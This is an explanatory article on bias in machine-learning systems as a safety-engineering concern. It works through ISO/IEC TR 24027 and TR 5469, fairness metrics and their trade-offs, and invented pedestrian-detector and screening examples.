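# Bias in AI-aided decision making as a safety concern for machine-learning systems

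## What bias, hazard and harm mean in safety engineering

Bias in AI-aided decision making is a systematic difference in how an AI system, or a person working with one, treats some people compared with others. It concerns safety engineers when the difference affects who gets hurt. For example, a car's emergency brake may rely on a camera and a trained model that detects people in the road. In tests the model misses 2% of them, and the manufacturer accepts that figure. But the model misses people who push a pram or use a wheelchair far more often than people who simply walk, so the brake is much less reliable for them than the test result suggests.

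Fairness specialists would call this fault a bias, while safety engineers would look for a hazard and a harm. Two standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), use both vocabularies in their documents.

### Bias, fairness and automation bias

*Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (ISO/IEC TR 24027, 2021) defines bias as any systematic difference in the treatment of certain objects, people or groups compared with others. Treatment includes perception, prediction and decisions, so a camera model that detects prams less reliably than other objects is biased in this sense. The term is neutral, since a classifier must treat pedestrians differently from lamp posts to tell them apart. Bias is unwanted when the system's objectives do not call for it. Even a systematic error may do no damage. In the report's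 example, a self-driving car regularly mistakes mailboxes for fire hydrants, which makes no difference as long as it avoids both equally.

The same document distinguishes fairness from bias and deliberately leaves fairness undefined, because views of what is fair vary across cultures, generations and political opinions. Fairness concerns a system's effects on people, and a process can be biased yet fair, or unbiased yet unfair. A university that hires mostly people with the relevant qualifications has a biased policy that many would call fair. If it rejected every applicant, it would show no bias, but the qualified applicants would still have reason to complain.

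Automation bias is the tendency of users to favour an automated system's suggestion and ignore contrary information from other sources, even when that information is correct. It matters wherever a person makes the final decision after seeing an AI system's output.

### Harm, hazard, risk and systematic failure

The safety vocabulary comes from IEC 61508, the basic standard for safety-related electrical and electronic systems. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), adopts its definitions. Harm is physical injury, or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable. A safe system may therefore still occasionally hurt someone. How much risk is tolerable depends on the context and the current state of the art.

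Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, show how these terms connect for an automated vehicle. In public traffic a collision with a pedestrian is always possible, but the hazard stays latent until the vehicle does something wrong near one, such as failing to slow down. If nothing then brings the situation under control, harm follows. The probability of harm depends on how often the wrong behaviour arises, how long the vehicle operates near pedestrians, and how often someone or something can still avert the collision. A biased detector makes the wrong behaviour more frequent around some pedestrians than others.

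IEC 61508 also distinguishes systematic failures from random hardware failures. A systematic failure has a definite cause in the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or documentation, and only a change to that cause removes it. Bias fits this description well. If a model's training images contained few prams, every car that uses the model will tend to miss prams, and a second identical computer on board will miss the same ones.

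### How an average hides a group

Engineers count a detector's errors with a confusion matrix, a table that sets the true situation against the system's report.

| | System reports a person | System reports nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Person in the road | True positive | False negative (a miss) |
| Nobody in the road | False positive | True negative |

The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of real cases that the system fails to detect. It equals the number of false negatives divided by the sum of false negatives and true positives. For an emergency braking system, a false negative is the error most likely to injure a pedestrian. False positives are also dangerous, because a car that brakes when nobody is there may be hit from behind.

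Here are some invented numbers for the detector with the 2% miss rate.

| | People in the road | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 9,000 | 108 | 1.2% |
| With a pram or wheelchair | 1,000 | 92 | 9.2% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 200 | 2.0% |

The overall miss rate is an average weighted by group size: 0.9 × 1.2% + 0.1 × 9.2% = 2.0%. A person in the smaller group is nearly eight times as likely to be missed. The overall rate would also be 2% if the model missed no one in the larger group and 20% of the people in the smaller one. If a group made up only 2% of the people in the road, the model could miss all of them and still have an overall rate of 2%, provided it missed no one else.

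ISO/IEC's bias report proposes dividing the test data by relevant characteristics and comparing error rates between the groups. Combinations of characteristics should also be compared, because a system can appear unbiased by gender and by race and still be biased against people of a particular gender and race. Estimates for small groups are less precise, however. A test on 1,000 people would include about 100 from the smaller group and record around nine misses, so the estimated miss rate for that group would have a margin of error of roughly plus or minus six percentage points.

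### Which losses count as harm

The pram case is a safety matter because a collision injures people. Suppose a model that scores loan applications rejects creditworthy people in one group eight times as often as creditworthy people in other groups. The arithmetic is the same, but the IEC 61508 definition of harm does not cover this case, because a refused loan injures nobody and damages no property.

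Whether bias counts as a safety concern depends on whether that definition suits machine learning. If harm means injury or damage, bias is a safety matter only when it leads to one of them, but if harm includes any serious loss to people, a denied job or benefit can count too. Some cases are hard to classify. For example, a patient whom a model wrongly passes over for treatment may suffer damage to health, but less directly than a pedestrian hit by a car. Lawmakers also have to choose what to cover, and the European Union's AI Act protects fundamental rights alongside health and safety.

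Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, stated the wide reading in terms of decision theory. Every outcome has a cost that society can measure, sometimes with difficulty, and an unwanted outcome is a harm if its cost, of whatever kind, passes some threshold of severity. Safety means reducing both risk, which is the expected cost of harm when the probabilities are known, and epistemic uncertainty, which arises when people lack the knowledge to assign the probabilities. Medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing are safety applications under this definition, but choosing the compression level of a video stream is not.

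Varshney's argument about averages bears more directly on bias. Developers usually train a model to minimise its average loss over a sample, and the mathematical case for doing so assumes that the sample is representative and large. Neither assumption is secure in consequential applications. The sample may come from a different population, or it may contain almost nobody like the person being assessed, and then the output depends on assumptions built into the model. A model used on only a handful of patients also makes too few predictions for its average loss to approach the expected value. Varshney argues that the maximum error matters more than the average for such a model.

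Varshney also treats fairness as a kind of safety factor, like the extra strength an engineer builds into a beam. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, a longer version of the argument, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) suggest capping the risk of harm to a protected group, such as one defined by race or gender, at 5/4 of the risk to everyone else. With miss rates of 9.2% and 1.2%, the invented detector far exceeds that limit. Their printed formula, however, adds up the losses in each group without dividing by the size of the group, so the limit protects a minority only if the formula is changed to compare rates. As printed, the detector would pass, because 92 misses against 108 is a ratio of only 0.85.

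Even under this broad reading, Varshney and Alemzadeh do not count an algorithm that shows someone adverts for lower-paid jobs as a safety issue, because the loss is delayed and only hypothetical. This distinction is hard to defend, because much of the damage from a refused loan also comes later and depends on what else happens. The two cases seem to differ only in degree.

Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, takes a similarly broad view, drawing on system safety, the approach that the engineer Nancy Leveson developed for complex automated systems. Leveson defines a hazard as a system state that, under particular worst-case conditions, will lead to an accident, meaning a loss. The definition does not limit losses to bodily harm, so what counts as a hazard depends on which losses the analysts set out to prevent.

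Dobbe applies this to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities used a risk classification system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many families fell deep into debt and had to sell their homes, and there were divorces and suicides. Dobbe argues that the authorities had no model of how a wrong classification would affect a family's finances and health. With one, they could have set safety constraints, including proper legal protection for families who disputed the accusation. The suicides would count as harm even on the narrow reading, but an analysis limited to the software's reliability would probably not have covered them.

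The system view also implies that bias can return even after a model gets a good fairness score. Dobbe's example is predictive policing. Officers make more arrests in neighbourhoods that they already patrol heavily, those arrests enter the next set of training data, and the bias returns regardless of how the developers corrected the model. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general argument that tests of fairness or robustness are necessary but do not on their own establish that a system is safe, because they describe only a component.

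### Why engineers keep the narrow sense

Engineers have practical reasons for using a restricted definition. *Managing Inherent Risk* (2026), a paper on defence systems, points out that the standard definition ties each risk to one specific harm with its own probability and severity. Engineers can therefore count risks, analyse them event by event and treat them separately. A refused loan is hard to fit into this scheme because there is no agreed scale for comparing its severity with that of a fractured skull.

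Clear definitions also help people communicate. Nolte and colleagues observe that people can agree that automated vehicles must be "safe" while meaning quite different things by the word. A manufacturer seeking approval for a vehicle cannot be sure what it has to prove if the regulation uses vague terms.

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, find the narrow sense inadequate even for cars. Standards already define it differently. The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 counts only injury to people, whereas UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, also counts harm to animals, property and the environment. Their thought experiment about how harm is distributed matters more for bias. In it, automation halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. With invented figures, total deaths fall from 100 to 50 while pedestrian deaths rise from 20 to 40. Many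 people would still consider this result unacceptable, even though total risk has fallen.

Every harm in that example is physical, so an engineer could keep the IEC 61508 definition of harm and still object to the detector that misses prams. Which losses count is a separate question from whether their distribution counts. Koopman and Widen address both questions by broadening the definition of risk to include patterns of losses and their importance to the people affected. Nolte and colleagues reply that established definitions of risk can already accommodate this. They would keep the formula of probability and severity and extend the definition of harm to include violations of stakeholders' values, such as mobility or legality.

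Safety engineers often present their evidence as an assurance case, a structured argument that a system has a stated property, usually safety. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) instead proposes an assurance case whose main claim is that the system is ethically acceptable, with separate branches for justice, benefit, the avoidance of unjustified harm and respect for human autonomy. Non-discrimination appears under both justice and the avoidance of harm. Engineers can still analyse physical risk in their usual way, but somebody has to weigh the branches against each other.

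In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) reject any definition of AI safety by method and argue that the field should include all research that aims to reduce harm from AI systems, including work on bias. They point out that if AI safety meant only applying the methods of safety engineering, it would exclude useful work that prevents harm by other means.

Many AI researchers use "safety" differently, to mean preventing catastrophes caused by highly capable systems. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Part of that gap comes from the sorting rule, which classified research on harm to people and groups as ethics.

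### Two routes from bias to harm

Bias can cause harm, in either sense, through errors that concentrate in one group, as with the prams. ISO/IEC traces this kind of unwanted bias to human thinking, data and engineering decisions. Bias can also cause harm when a user accepts an error that he or she could have caught.

The two routes compound each other. Suppose a model with the detector's miss rates screens medical scans, and a radiologist then reads each scan. Among 1,000 patients with the disease in the smaller group, the model misses 92. If the radiologist catches three quarters of these misses, 23 patients remain undiagnosed. If the radiologist catches only one quarter because of trust in the model, 69 do. In the larger group, the same change raises the number from 3 to 9 per 1,000, so the gap between the groups grows from 20 patients per 1,000 to 60. This calculation assumes that the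 radiologist spots errors equally well in both groups, which only experiments with clinicians can check.

Requiring a human to review every output does not by itself close the second route. Dobbe follows Leveson in treating operator error as a product of the operator's working environment, and cites critics who fear that mandatory oversight will turn into rubber-stamping. Reviewers would then take the blame for failures they had little or no control over.

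## ISO/IEC TR 24027, the technical report on bias

ISO and IEC published TR 24027 in November 2021. The 39-page document comes from SC 42, the artificial intelligence subcommittee of a joint ISO and IEC technical committee, to which national standards organisations can send representatives. It covers AI systems in general, especially those that help people make decisions.

A technical report informs its readers and sets no requirements, so a manufacturer can neither comply with it nor breach it. ISO/IEC therefore writes "can" where a standard would write "shall". For example, stakeholders can specify a limit for false negatives, and evaluators can check a sample of the labels. ISO/IEC TR 24027 does not define harm or hazard, and functional-safety engineers turn to ISO/IEC TR 5469 for those. They can use TR 24027 as a catalogue of causes and measurements of bias.

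### Three sources of unwanted bias

The catalogue of causes has three parts: human cognitive bias, data bias and engineering decisions.

Human cognitive bias arises when people process and interpret information. It includes the tendency to notice evidence that confirms an existing belief and to favour one's own group. Both can distort a safety requirement before anyone collects data. Developers tend to think of conditions like their own, so a team of people who all walk easily may picture only upright adults when writing a requirement to detect pedestrians. If they then recruit colleagues as test subjects, the test will leave out the same pedestrians as the requirement. ISO/IEC puts automation bias in this category too, although it affects the people who use a finished system more than the people who build it.

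Data bias is a property of the data that makes a system perform better or worse for some groups. A set of training images may contain few members of a group, or show them only in good light. Records may also be less complete for one group than another. Fragmented care leaves gaps in some patients' medical histories, and a model may then make poorer predictions about them.

Labels cause a less visible problem when developers cannot observe what they want to predict and use a substitute. Suppose 100 patients in one group have a disease, but doctors have diagnosed only 70 of them, and the developers label the other 30 as healthy. A model that finds 63 of the 70 diagnosed cases and none of the others has a measured miss rate of 10% but a real miss rate of 37%. Testing will not reveal the difference if the test labels come from the same doctors.

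Engineering decisions include the choice of input features, the type of model and its settings. Many classifiers produce a score, and engineers set a threshold above which the system acts. If the model later learns from new data, its scores can shift and the old threshold may no longer suit every group. In a braking system, wheelchair users who used to score just above the threshold could fall just below it, while people on foot remain well above. The type of model can also disadvantage some groups. A model that examines each camera image separately will do worse with people who are recognisable mainly by how they move.

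These sources of bias contribute to one another. ISO/IEC TR 24027 illustrates this with language. Ordinary text contains society's prejudices, and a model that learns from it to represent words as lists of numbers picks them up. An engineer then uses those numbers as the input to another model, which inherits the prejudices and may add biases of its own. The pram detector's bias could arise in a similar way. Planners thinking of adults on foot might send camera cars to business districts on weekday mornings, so the images would contain few prams. Engineers might then choose the threshold that gives the fewest errors overall, which would be too high for most prams. Lowering the threshold would help, but the model would still have learned little about prams.

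Some bias starts with faulty equipment. For example, a sensor may fail and produce extreme readings that enter the training data. IEC 61508 classes the sensor's fault as a random hardware failure. Once a model has learned from those readings, however, the failure becomes systematic, because every copy of the model contains the same error and replacing the sensor does not remove it.

### Judging a bias by its effect

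ISO/IEC TR 24027 classes the effects of bias as positive, neutral or negative. A voice assistant that fails to understand people with speech impairments has a negative effect. The neutral example is a car that mistakes mailboxes for fire hydrants, provided it has an equally strong preference for avoiding each. In hazard analysis, engineers likewise trace an error through the rest of the system to see whether it can lead to a loss, so a frequent error may matter less than a rare one.

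"Neutral" therefore describes the whole car, and it may stop being true when another part of the car changes. Suppose a later software version locates the car by matching fire hydrants to a map. A mailbox mistaken for a hydrant could then shift the estimated position, perhaps by enough to put the car in the wrong lane, even though the classifier's bias has not changed. A hazard analysis would record as an assumption that the car avoids both objects equally, and somebody would have to recheck this after each update.

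The condition is also too weak for objects that behave differently. If the classifier confuses a person standing at the kerb with a lamp post, the car may steer around both with equal care. But the person may step into the road, and a car that has recognised a person can slow down in case they do. The confusion would be neutral only if the car treated both objects as if they might move.

### Four measures of fairness

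ISO/IEC TR 24027 gives formulas for four fairness metrics to measure bias in a classifier. The versions below are for a system with two possible outputs, 1 and 0. Y is the true situation, Ŷ is the system's output, and Pₘ and Pₙ are probabilities within any two groups, m and n. For a pedestrian detector, Y = 1 means that a person is in the road, Ŷ = 1 means that the system reports one, and 0 means no person in either case. The vertical bar means "given that".

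- Equalized odds: Pₘ(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y) = Pₙ(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y), both when y is 1 and when y is 0
- Equality of opportunity: Pₘ(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1) = Pₙ(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1)
- Demographic parity: Pₘ(Ŷ = 1) = Pₙ(Ŷ = 1)
- Predictive equality: Pₘ(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0) = Pₙ(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0)

If a miss injures someone, equality of opportunity is the first measure to check. It requires equal detection rates across groups, and therefore equal miss rates. The invented pram detector fails because it detects 98.8% of people who are simply walking and 90.8% of people with a pram or wheelchair. Predictive equality requires equal false alarm rates, which matters when a false alarm is dangerous, as when a car brakes hard for nothing or a healthy patient has an unnecessary operation. Equalized odds requires both. Demographic parity compares only how often the system gives each output, regardless of whether the output is right.

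The meaning of a fairness score depends on which outcome the developers call positive, so an assessor needs to know this before interpreting the score. In ISO/IEC's loan examples, a positive case is a creditworthy applicant, so a false negative is an unjustified refusal. If the developers had instead defined a positive case as a person who will default, equality of opportunity would compare how often the system correctly identifies such people in each group.

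One of the loan examples shows how little demographic parity guarantees. The lender uses it as the only test, and the figures below are for 100 applicants in each group.

| | Immigrants | Non-immigrants |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy applicants | 80 | 70 |
| Creditworthy but refused | 15 | 5 |
| Not creditworthy but accepted | 5 | 5 |
| Refused in total | 30 | 30 |
| Share of creditworthy applicants refused | 19% | 7% |

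The model passes because it rejects 30% of each group, but it fails the other three tests. If the creditworthy applicants were ill patients and acceptance were a referral to a specialist, the hospital would refer 70% of each group but overlook 19% of the ill patients in one group and 7% in the other.

In the other loan example, a more careful lender decides before testing that false negatives matter more than false positives, and requires demographic parity and equality of opportunity to within two percentage points. The model accepts 88 of 90 creditworthy immigrants and 89 of 90 creditworthy non-immigrants, and ISO/IEC considers it ready to deploy. But the two results differ by only one applicant, and with samples of this size the estimated gap has a margin of error of nearly four points, so the test can't show that the true gap is below two. A test for a safety-related system would need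 far more people in each group.

Equality between groups also doesn't guarantee good performance. A detector that misses half of all pedestrians in every group satisfies equality of opportunity, and engineers could close a gap by making the detector worse for the group it serves best. A safety argument therefore needs a limit on each group's miss rate as well as on the gap between groups. ISO/IEC TR 24027 mentions an alternative called minimax fairness, in which developers try to minimize the error for the worst-served group, but gives no formula for it. This is closer to Varshney's concern with the maximum error.

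### Why the measures conflict

A system can treat two groups identically by one measure and very differently by another. Suppose a screening model has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10% in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds. The disease affects 10% of one group and 30% of the other. For 1,000 people in each group, the results would be:

| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 30% |
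|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 100 | 300 |
| Correct alarms | 90 | 270 |
| Misses | 10 | 30 |
| False alarms | 90 | 70 |
| All alarms | 180 | 340 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 50% | 79% |

An alarm is right half the time in the low-prevalence group and about four times in five in the other. This difference comes from prevalence rather than from the model. The low-prevalence group has more healthy people, so the same false-alarm rate produces more false alarms.

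Alexandra Chouldechova, in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), expressed the relationship as an equation. If p is the prevalence and v is the share of alarms that are correct, then

false alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − miss rate).

If two groups have the same v and the same miss rate but different prevalence, their false alarm rates must differ, unless the system raises no false alarms at all. In the example, for 79% of alarms in the low-prevalence group to be correct while the system still detects 90% of cases, that group's false alarm rate must fall from 10% to 2.6%. That would take a better model, because raising the existing model's threshold for that group would make it miss more people who have the disease.

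Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2017). They considered three conditions for a fair score. It should be calibrated in each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 30% turn out to be real cases. The average score of real cases should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of people who are not cases. All three conditions can hold only if prevalence is equal in both groups or the score predicts perfectly. ISO/IEC cites this paper for the remark that reducing one kind of bias can increase another, but does not state the theorem.

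Demographic parity conflicts with equal detection for a simpler reason. In the example, the model raises an alarm for 18% of the low-prevalence group and 34% of the high-prevalence group. If the hospital limited alarms to 18% in both groups, the model could flag only 180 people in the high-prevalence group, where 300 have the disease. At least 120 of those 300, or 40%, would go undetected even if every alarm were correct.

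When a miss is much more harmful than a false alarm, the reasonable choice is usually to keep miss rates low and similar across groups, and to accept that alarms are less reliable in one group. The people who act on the alarms should know about this difference. If doctors find that half the alarms in one group are false and start to dismiss them, more patients in that group will go untreated, even though the model misses the same share of cases in both groups.

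### Treating bias through the life cycle

ISO/IEC TR 24027 organises its advice on treating bias by the stages of a system's life. At inception, before anyone trains a model, the organisation should find out whom the system may affect, including people who never use it, and talk to them. A design team member who belongs to a group cannot speak for everyone in that group. The organisation should also examine its data sources and set acceptance criteria, such as a maximum false negative rate as well as a figure for overall accuracy. Setting the criteria this early matters for safety because a team that has already seen its results can easily choose a limit that its model meets.

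During design and development, deleting sensitive features such as gender or ethnicity often fails to remove bias because other features carry the same information, as a postcode does for race and income. Developers can also give more weight to under-represented groups in the training data, add a penalty for group differences to the quantity that training minimises, or set a different decision threshold for each group after training. Separate thresholds could work in a screening programme that records each patient's age, but they would be less useful in a car, which would have to recognise a wheelchair before it could apply the threshold for wheelchair users.

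ISO/IEC TR 24027 also suggests collecting the same ratio of positive to negative examples for every group. If a disease is three times as common in one group as in another, a model trained on this balanced data may misjudge how likely the disease is in both groups. Developers would then have to correct the model's scores before doctors could read them as probabilities.

Verification and validation should use data from an independent source and, preferably, a separate team. Evaluators compare error rates between groups and can use outside data, such as census records, to find bias linked to a characteristic that is not an input to the system. They can also recruit a varied group of testers to try to make the system fail. ISO/IEC notes that tests usually succeed only to the extent that someone has already identified what could go wrong. For example, a team that has never thought about prams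 will not compare the system's miss rate for prams with its other miss rates.

After deployment, the population may change or an organisation may start to use the system in a new place, so the operator has to keep measuring bias. Developers should also tell users about known weaknesses and document the error rates for each group. Otherwise, a hospital that buys a model from another country may be unable to tell whether anyone has tested it on patients like its own. Suppliers sometimes withhold such details for commercial reasons, and ISO/IEC suggests writing bias-related terms into the purchase contract.

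### What later documents add

SC 42 turned much of this advice into requirements in the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 12791, *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024). An organisation that follows it must set tolerances for correctness before evaluating the system and must justify them in writing. If correctness differs between groups, the organisation must tell the relevant stakeholders and explain why.

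The specification sets no tolerances, because it is meant for every context in which people use classifiers. A company could choose a generous limit, but it would have to record its reasons and declare which stakeholders took part in the decision. Those stakeholders would have to state whether they are satisfied with how the system operates.

The final draft, which ISO/IEC put to a vote in June 2024, comes closest to safety practice in its requirements for testing. Testers must examine the whole system as well as the model, and try extreme inputs for each group at risk to see whether the model is less robust for some groups than for others. A detector might perform equally well for all pedestrians in ordinary weather but start missing wheelchair users before others in heavy rain. An average over ordinary inputs would not show this difference. Where appropriate, testers must also work with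 real users to find out whether the interface encourages them to rely on the system too much.

The draft recommends higher decision thresholds to give more people a positive outcome, but this technique needs care in a safety setting. It works if the score measures the risk of default and the lender accepts everyone below the threshold. A pedestrian detector acts on scores above its threshold, so raising the threshold would make it miss more people.

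The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has its own standard on algorithmic bias, IEEE 7003-2024. According to Horizon's *IEEE P70003 Standard on Algorithmic Bias is published!*, it came out in January 2025 after seven years of work. IEEE (2024) offers criteria for choosing validation data and guidelines for communicating the limits within which an algorithm has been validated. These limits matter because a detector tested only on city streets in daylight may behave differently on an unlit country road. The standard also suggests ways to prevent users from misreading outputs, for example by mistaking a correlation for a cause. Its central document is a "Bias Profile". IEEE separates productive bias from harmful bias, much as SC 42 separates the bias a system needs from unwanted bias.

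NIST SP 1270, *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, is an earlier parallel to these two documents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published it in March 2022. Like TR 24027, it gives guidance and sets no requirements. NIST sorts bias into systemic, human, and statistical or computational kinds. Systemic bias comes from the ordinary procedures of institutions, and ISO/IEC classifies it as human cognitive bias. NIST's separate category seems to fit the patients with fragmented records better, because their histories can have gaps even if no doctor or developer is prejudiced.

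### Revision and the Singapore edition

No revision of TR 24027 appeared to be under way in mid-2026. In June, ISO's list of SC 42 projects showed the report at stage 60.60 (published) rather than 90.92 (due for revision), and included no draft of a new edition. The British Standards Institution still listed ISO/IEC's 2021 edition as current in August.

Singapore adopted the report in 2026 as TR ISO/IEC TR 24027:2026. Despite the new date, the text is identical to ISO/IEC's 2021 version. The first "TR" stands for Technical Reference, Singapore's own category. The Biomedical and Health Standards Committee is responsible for the adoption, which suggests an interest in medical uses, but it added no medical content. The European standards bodies had already adopted the same text in December 2023.

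In March 2026, SC 42 also registered a project on bias in health care, ISO/IEC's *Identification and treatment of bias in AI by healthcare organizations* (2026), for hospitals, laboratories, pharmacies and other providers that buy, introduce and monitor AI systems. The planned document covers models that are less accurate for some demographic groups or that affect them differently. It leaves out automation bias among users, so a hospital that followed it would still need another way to find out how often its clinicians accept wrong outputs.

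## ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report on functional safety and AI

TR 24027 lists causes of bias and ways to measure it, but gives no method for deciding how reliable a safety-related model has to be. ISO and IEC addressed that question in TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, published in January 2024. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the same text that June.

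Engineers had little guidance on AI before then. *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, an article from KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardization, describes IEC 61508 as having no usable information on AI. Some other safety standards forbid AI. A working group of SC 42 therefore wrote TR 5469 together with experts responsible for IEC 61508. Like TR 24027, it sets no requirements. But *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) points out that courts and other organisations treat IEC documents as a guide to good practice whether or not they contain requirements.

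TR 5469 covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools that help engineers develop safety functions. A safety function brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, to protect against a particular hazardous event. One worked example in TR 5469 is a robot that carries materials around a warehouse. A neural network uses images from the robot's cameras to estimate the distance to everything in view. Ordinary software then builds a 3D picture of the scene and checks it for safety violations, such as a person too close to the robot. If it finds one, it stops the motor. This protective stop has to work for every worker, including one who uses a wheelchair.

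The network in this example never has to recognise a person, so nobody has to decide which shapes count as a worker, and this removes one source of bias. But the network can still misjudge the distance to some people more than to others. If few training images showed people in wheelchairs, it might overestimate the distance to a wheelchair user, and the robot would stop too late.

### Usage levels and technology classes

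ISO/IEC sorts uses of AI by their influence on the safety function. Most of the examples in this table are invented.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system; can make decisions automatically | The network behind the protective stop |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system; makes no automated decisions | Diagnosis of camera faults |
| B1 | Development only; the resulting function can make automated decisions | A tool that writes the stopping software |
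| B2 | Development only; no automated decisions | A tool that suggests test scenes to engineers |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | Software that steers the robot around people |
| D | Isolated from the safety function, with no effect on it | Stock-counting software on a separate computer |

Level C matters for bias because an unbiased safety function can still give unequal protection. Suppose a robot's protective stop fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed, regardless of who needs it. Suppose also that the robot's steering software makes the stop necessary in one of every 1,000 encounters with workers on foot, but in one of every 100 with wheelchair users. The robot then fails to stop in one encounter per million with workers on foot and one per 100,000 with wheelchair users. Testing the protective stop alone would not reveal this difference.

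The other half of the scheme classifies technology by how well engineers can demonstrate the properties that the application needs. They can develop and review Class I technology with existing safety standards. For Class II, those standards are sufficient only when supplemented with additional methods. For Class III, nobody yet knows sufficient methods. A single component can contain several classes. For example, the software libraries that run a neural network may belong to Class I, while the trained network is more likely to belong to Class II or III.

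At levels A1 to C, Class II technology needs requirements suited to the application, and ISO/IEC knew of no adequate methods for Class III when it published the report. At level D, existing risk-reduction concepts apply to every class. The scheme assumes that AI at levels A1 to C has finished learning before use. Ending learning before use prevents the robot from picking up new biases on site, but any existing bias stays until somebody retrains the network.

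A class describes a technology, so it can conceal differences between groups of people. A developer might have good methods and plenty of data to show that the robot stops for people on foot, but almost no recordings of wheelchair users. The evidence would justify Class II only for people on foot.

### From three stages to acceptance criteria

ISO/IEC TR 5469 divides building and running an AI system into three stages: acquiring data, inducing knowledge from data and human expertise (which includes training), and producing outputs. For each stage, engineers choose desirable properties, break them down into topics, find methods that address each topic and set acceptance criteria, sometimes with numerical limits. They then have to show, through an overall argument such as an assurance case, that these criteria are consistent with the tolerable level of risk.

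Egawa and Mariani (2022) trace verifiability through these steps in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, a set of slides on a draft of the report. One topic under verifiability is how to assess the network's performance. Engineers first define what counts as a correct output and which inputs they will evaluate. They then measure performance for pixels, images, sequences of images and the whole data set.

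None of these four measurements is broken down by groups of people, and the pixel score can be misleading. If a wheelchair user fills 5,000 of an image's million pixels, a network that gets the distance wrong for all 5,000 and right for the rest scores 99.5%. ISO/IEC warns that metrics reduce information and can obscure safety issues, and recommends using several.

The rule for tolerable risk can also hide a higher risk to one group. ISO/IEC TR 5469 mentions GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which compares the total risk of a new system with that of an existing one. GAMAB would permit the outcome in Koopman and Widen's thought experiment, where total road deaths fall while pedestrian deaths double. The report also mentions minimum endogenous mortality, which limits the risk that a new system adds for an individual. This rule would be more likely to reveal the higher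 risk to a group, provided that engineers calculate the risk for someone in that group.

### Where bias comes in

Clause 8 reviews the properties and risk factors of AI systems under headings such as automation, transparency, the environment and hardware. The table of contents has no heading on bias or fairness. Clause 8 mentions fairness only in a remark that systems with little transparency can pose risks to fairness, security and accountability.

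Clause 8 covers much of what TR 24027 classes as data bias under the name "data drift", a mismatch between the training data and the inputs a system receives in use. Its examples include training data that omit important cases. The name is misleading because "drift" suggests a change over time. An engineer who looked for drift by comparing this year's inputs with last year's would miss a gap present from the start.

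ISO/IEC TR 5469 lists biased or incomplete training data as a source of risk in clause 9, in a passage on missing specifications. With ordinary software, a reviewer can compare the program with a written specification and notice, for example, that it does not handle wheelchair users. In machine learning, the training data largely replace that specification. If the data include no wheelchair users, a network that fails to handle them violates no written requirement that a reviewer could check.

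Collecting more data does not necessarily help. According to the introduction to ISO/IEC TR 5469, an accumulation of common cases can bias a model away from rare but real ones. For example, a robot that records data while it works will mostly record people on foot.

### The four data criteria

In clause 9.3.3, ISO/IEC links the choice of data to the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), in which engineers list what could go wrong and how serious it would be. It sets out four criteria for training and test data on this basis.

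Criterion (a) requires data for every safety-relevant scenario in the HARA. Engineers specify the attributes relevant to each risk, which for a collision with a worker might include posture, height, mobility aids, clothing and lighting. How demanding the criterion is depends on how detailed the HARA is. If its only entry is "worker enters the robot's path", ten thousand images of people on foot would satisfy the criterion.

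Criterion (b) is that the test data cover all reasonable variations of the situations that cause a risk. Engineers check that data exist for each set of attributes and that the other attributes are not skewed, as they would be if every wheelchair user appeared in bright light. The number of combinations grows quickly. Four ways of moving (on foot, kneeling, in a wheelchair, pushing a trolley), three light levels, three directions of approach and three kinds of clothing make 108 combinations. ISO/IEC suggests combinatorial testing, which uses only some of these combinations. Twelve well-chosen scenes can include every pair of values, so a wheelchair user would appear at least once in dim light and at least once in dark clothing, but perhaps never in both. A single scene also gives almost no information about the miss rate.

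If the data are unbalanced, developers can collect more, remove some of the common cases or generate new scenes by simulation. ISO/IEC says simulation avoids systematic bias that a real test can introduce. However, a simulator that contains only standing figures has the same gap as a photo collection that contains only standing people. The risk assessment that ISO/IEC also recommends for the simulator should reveal this gap.

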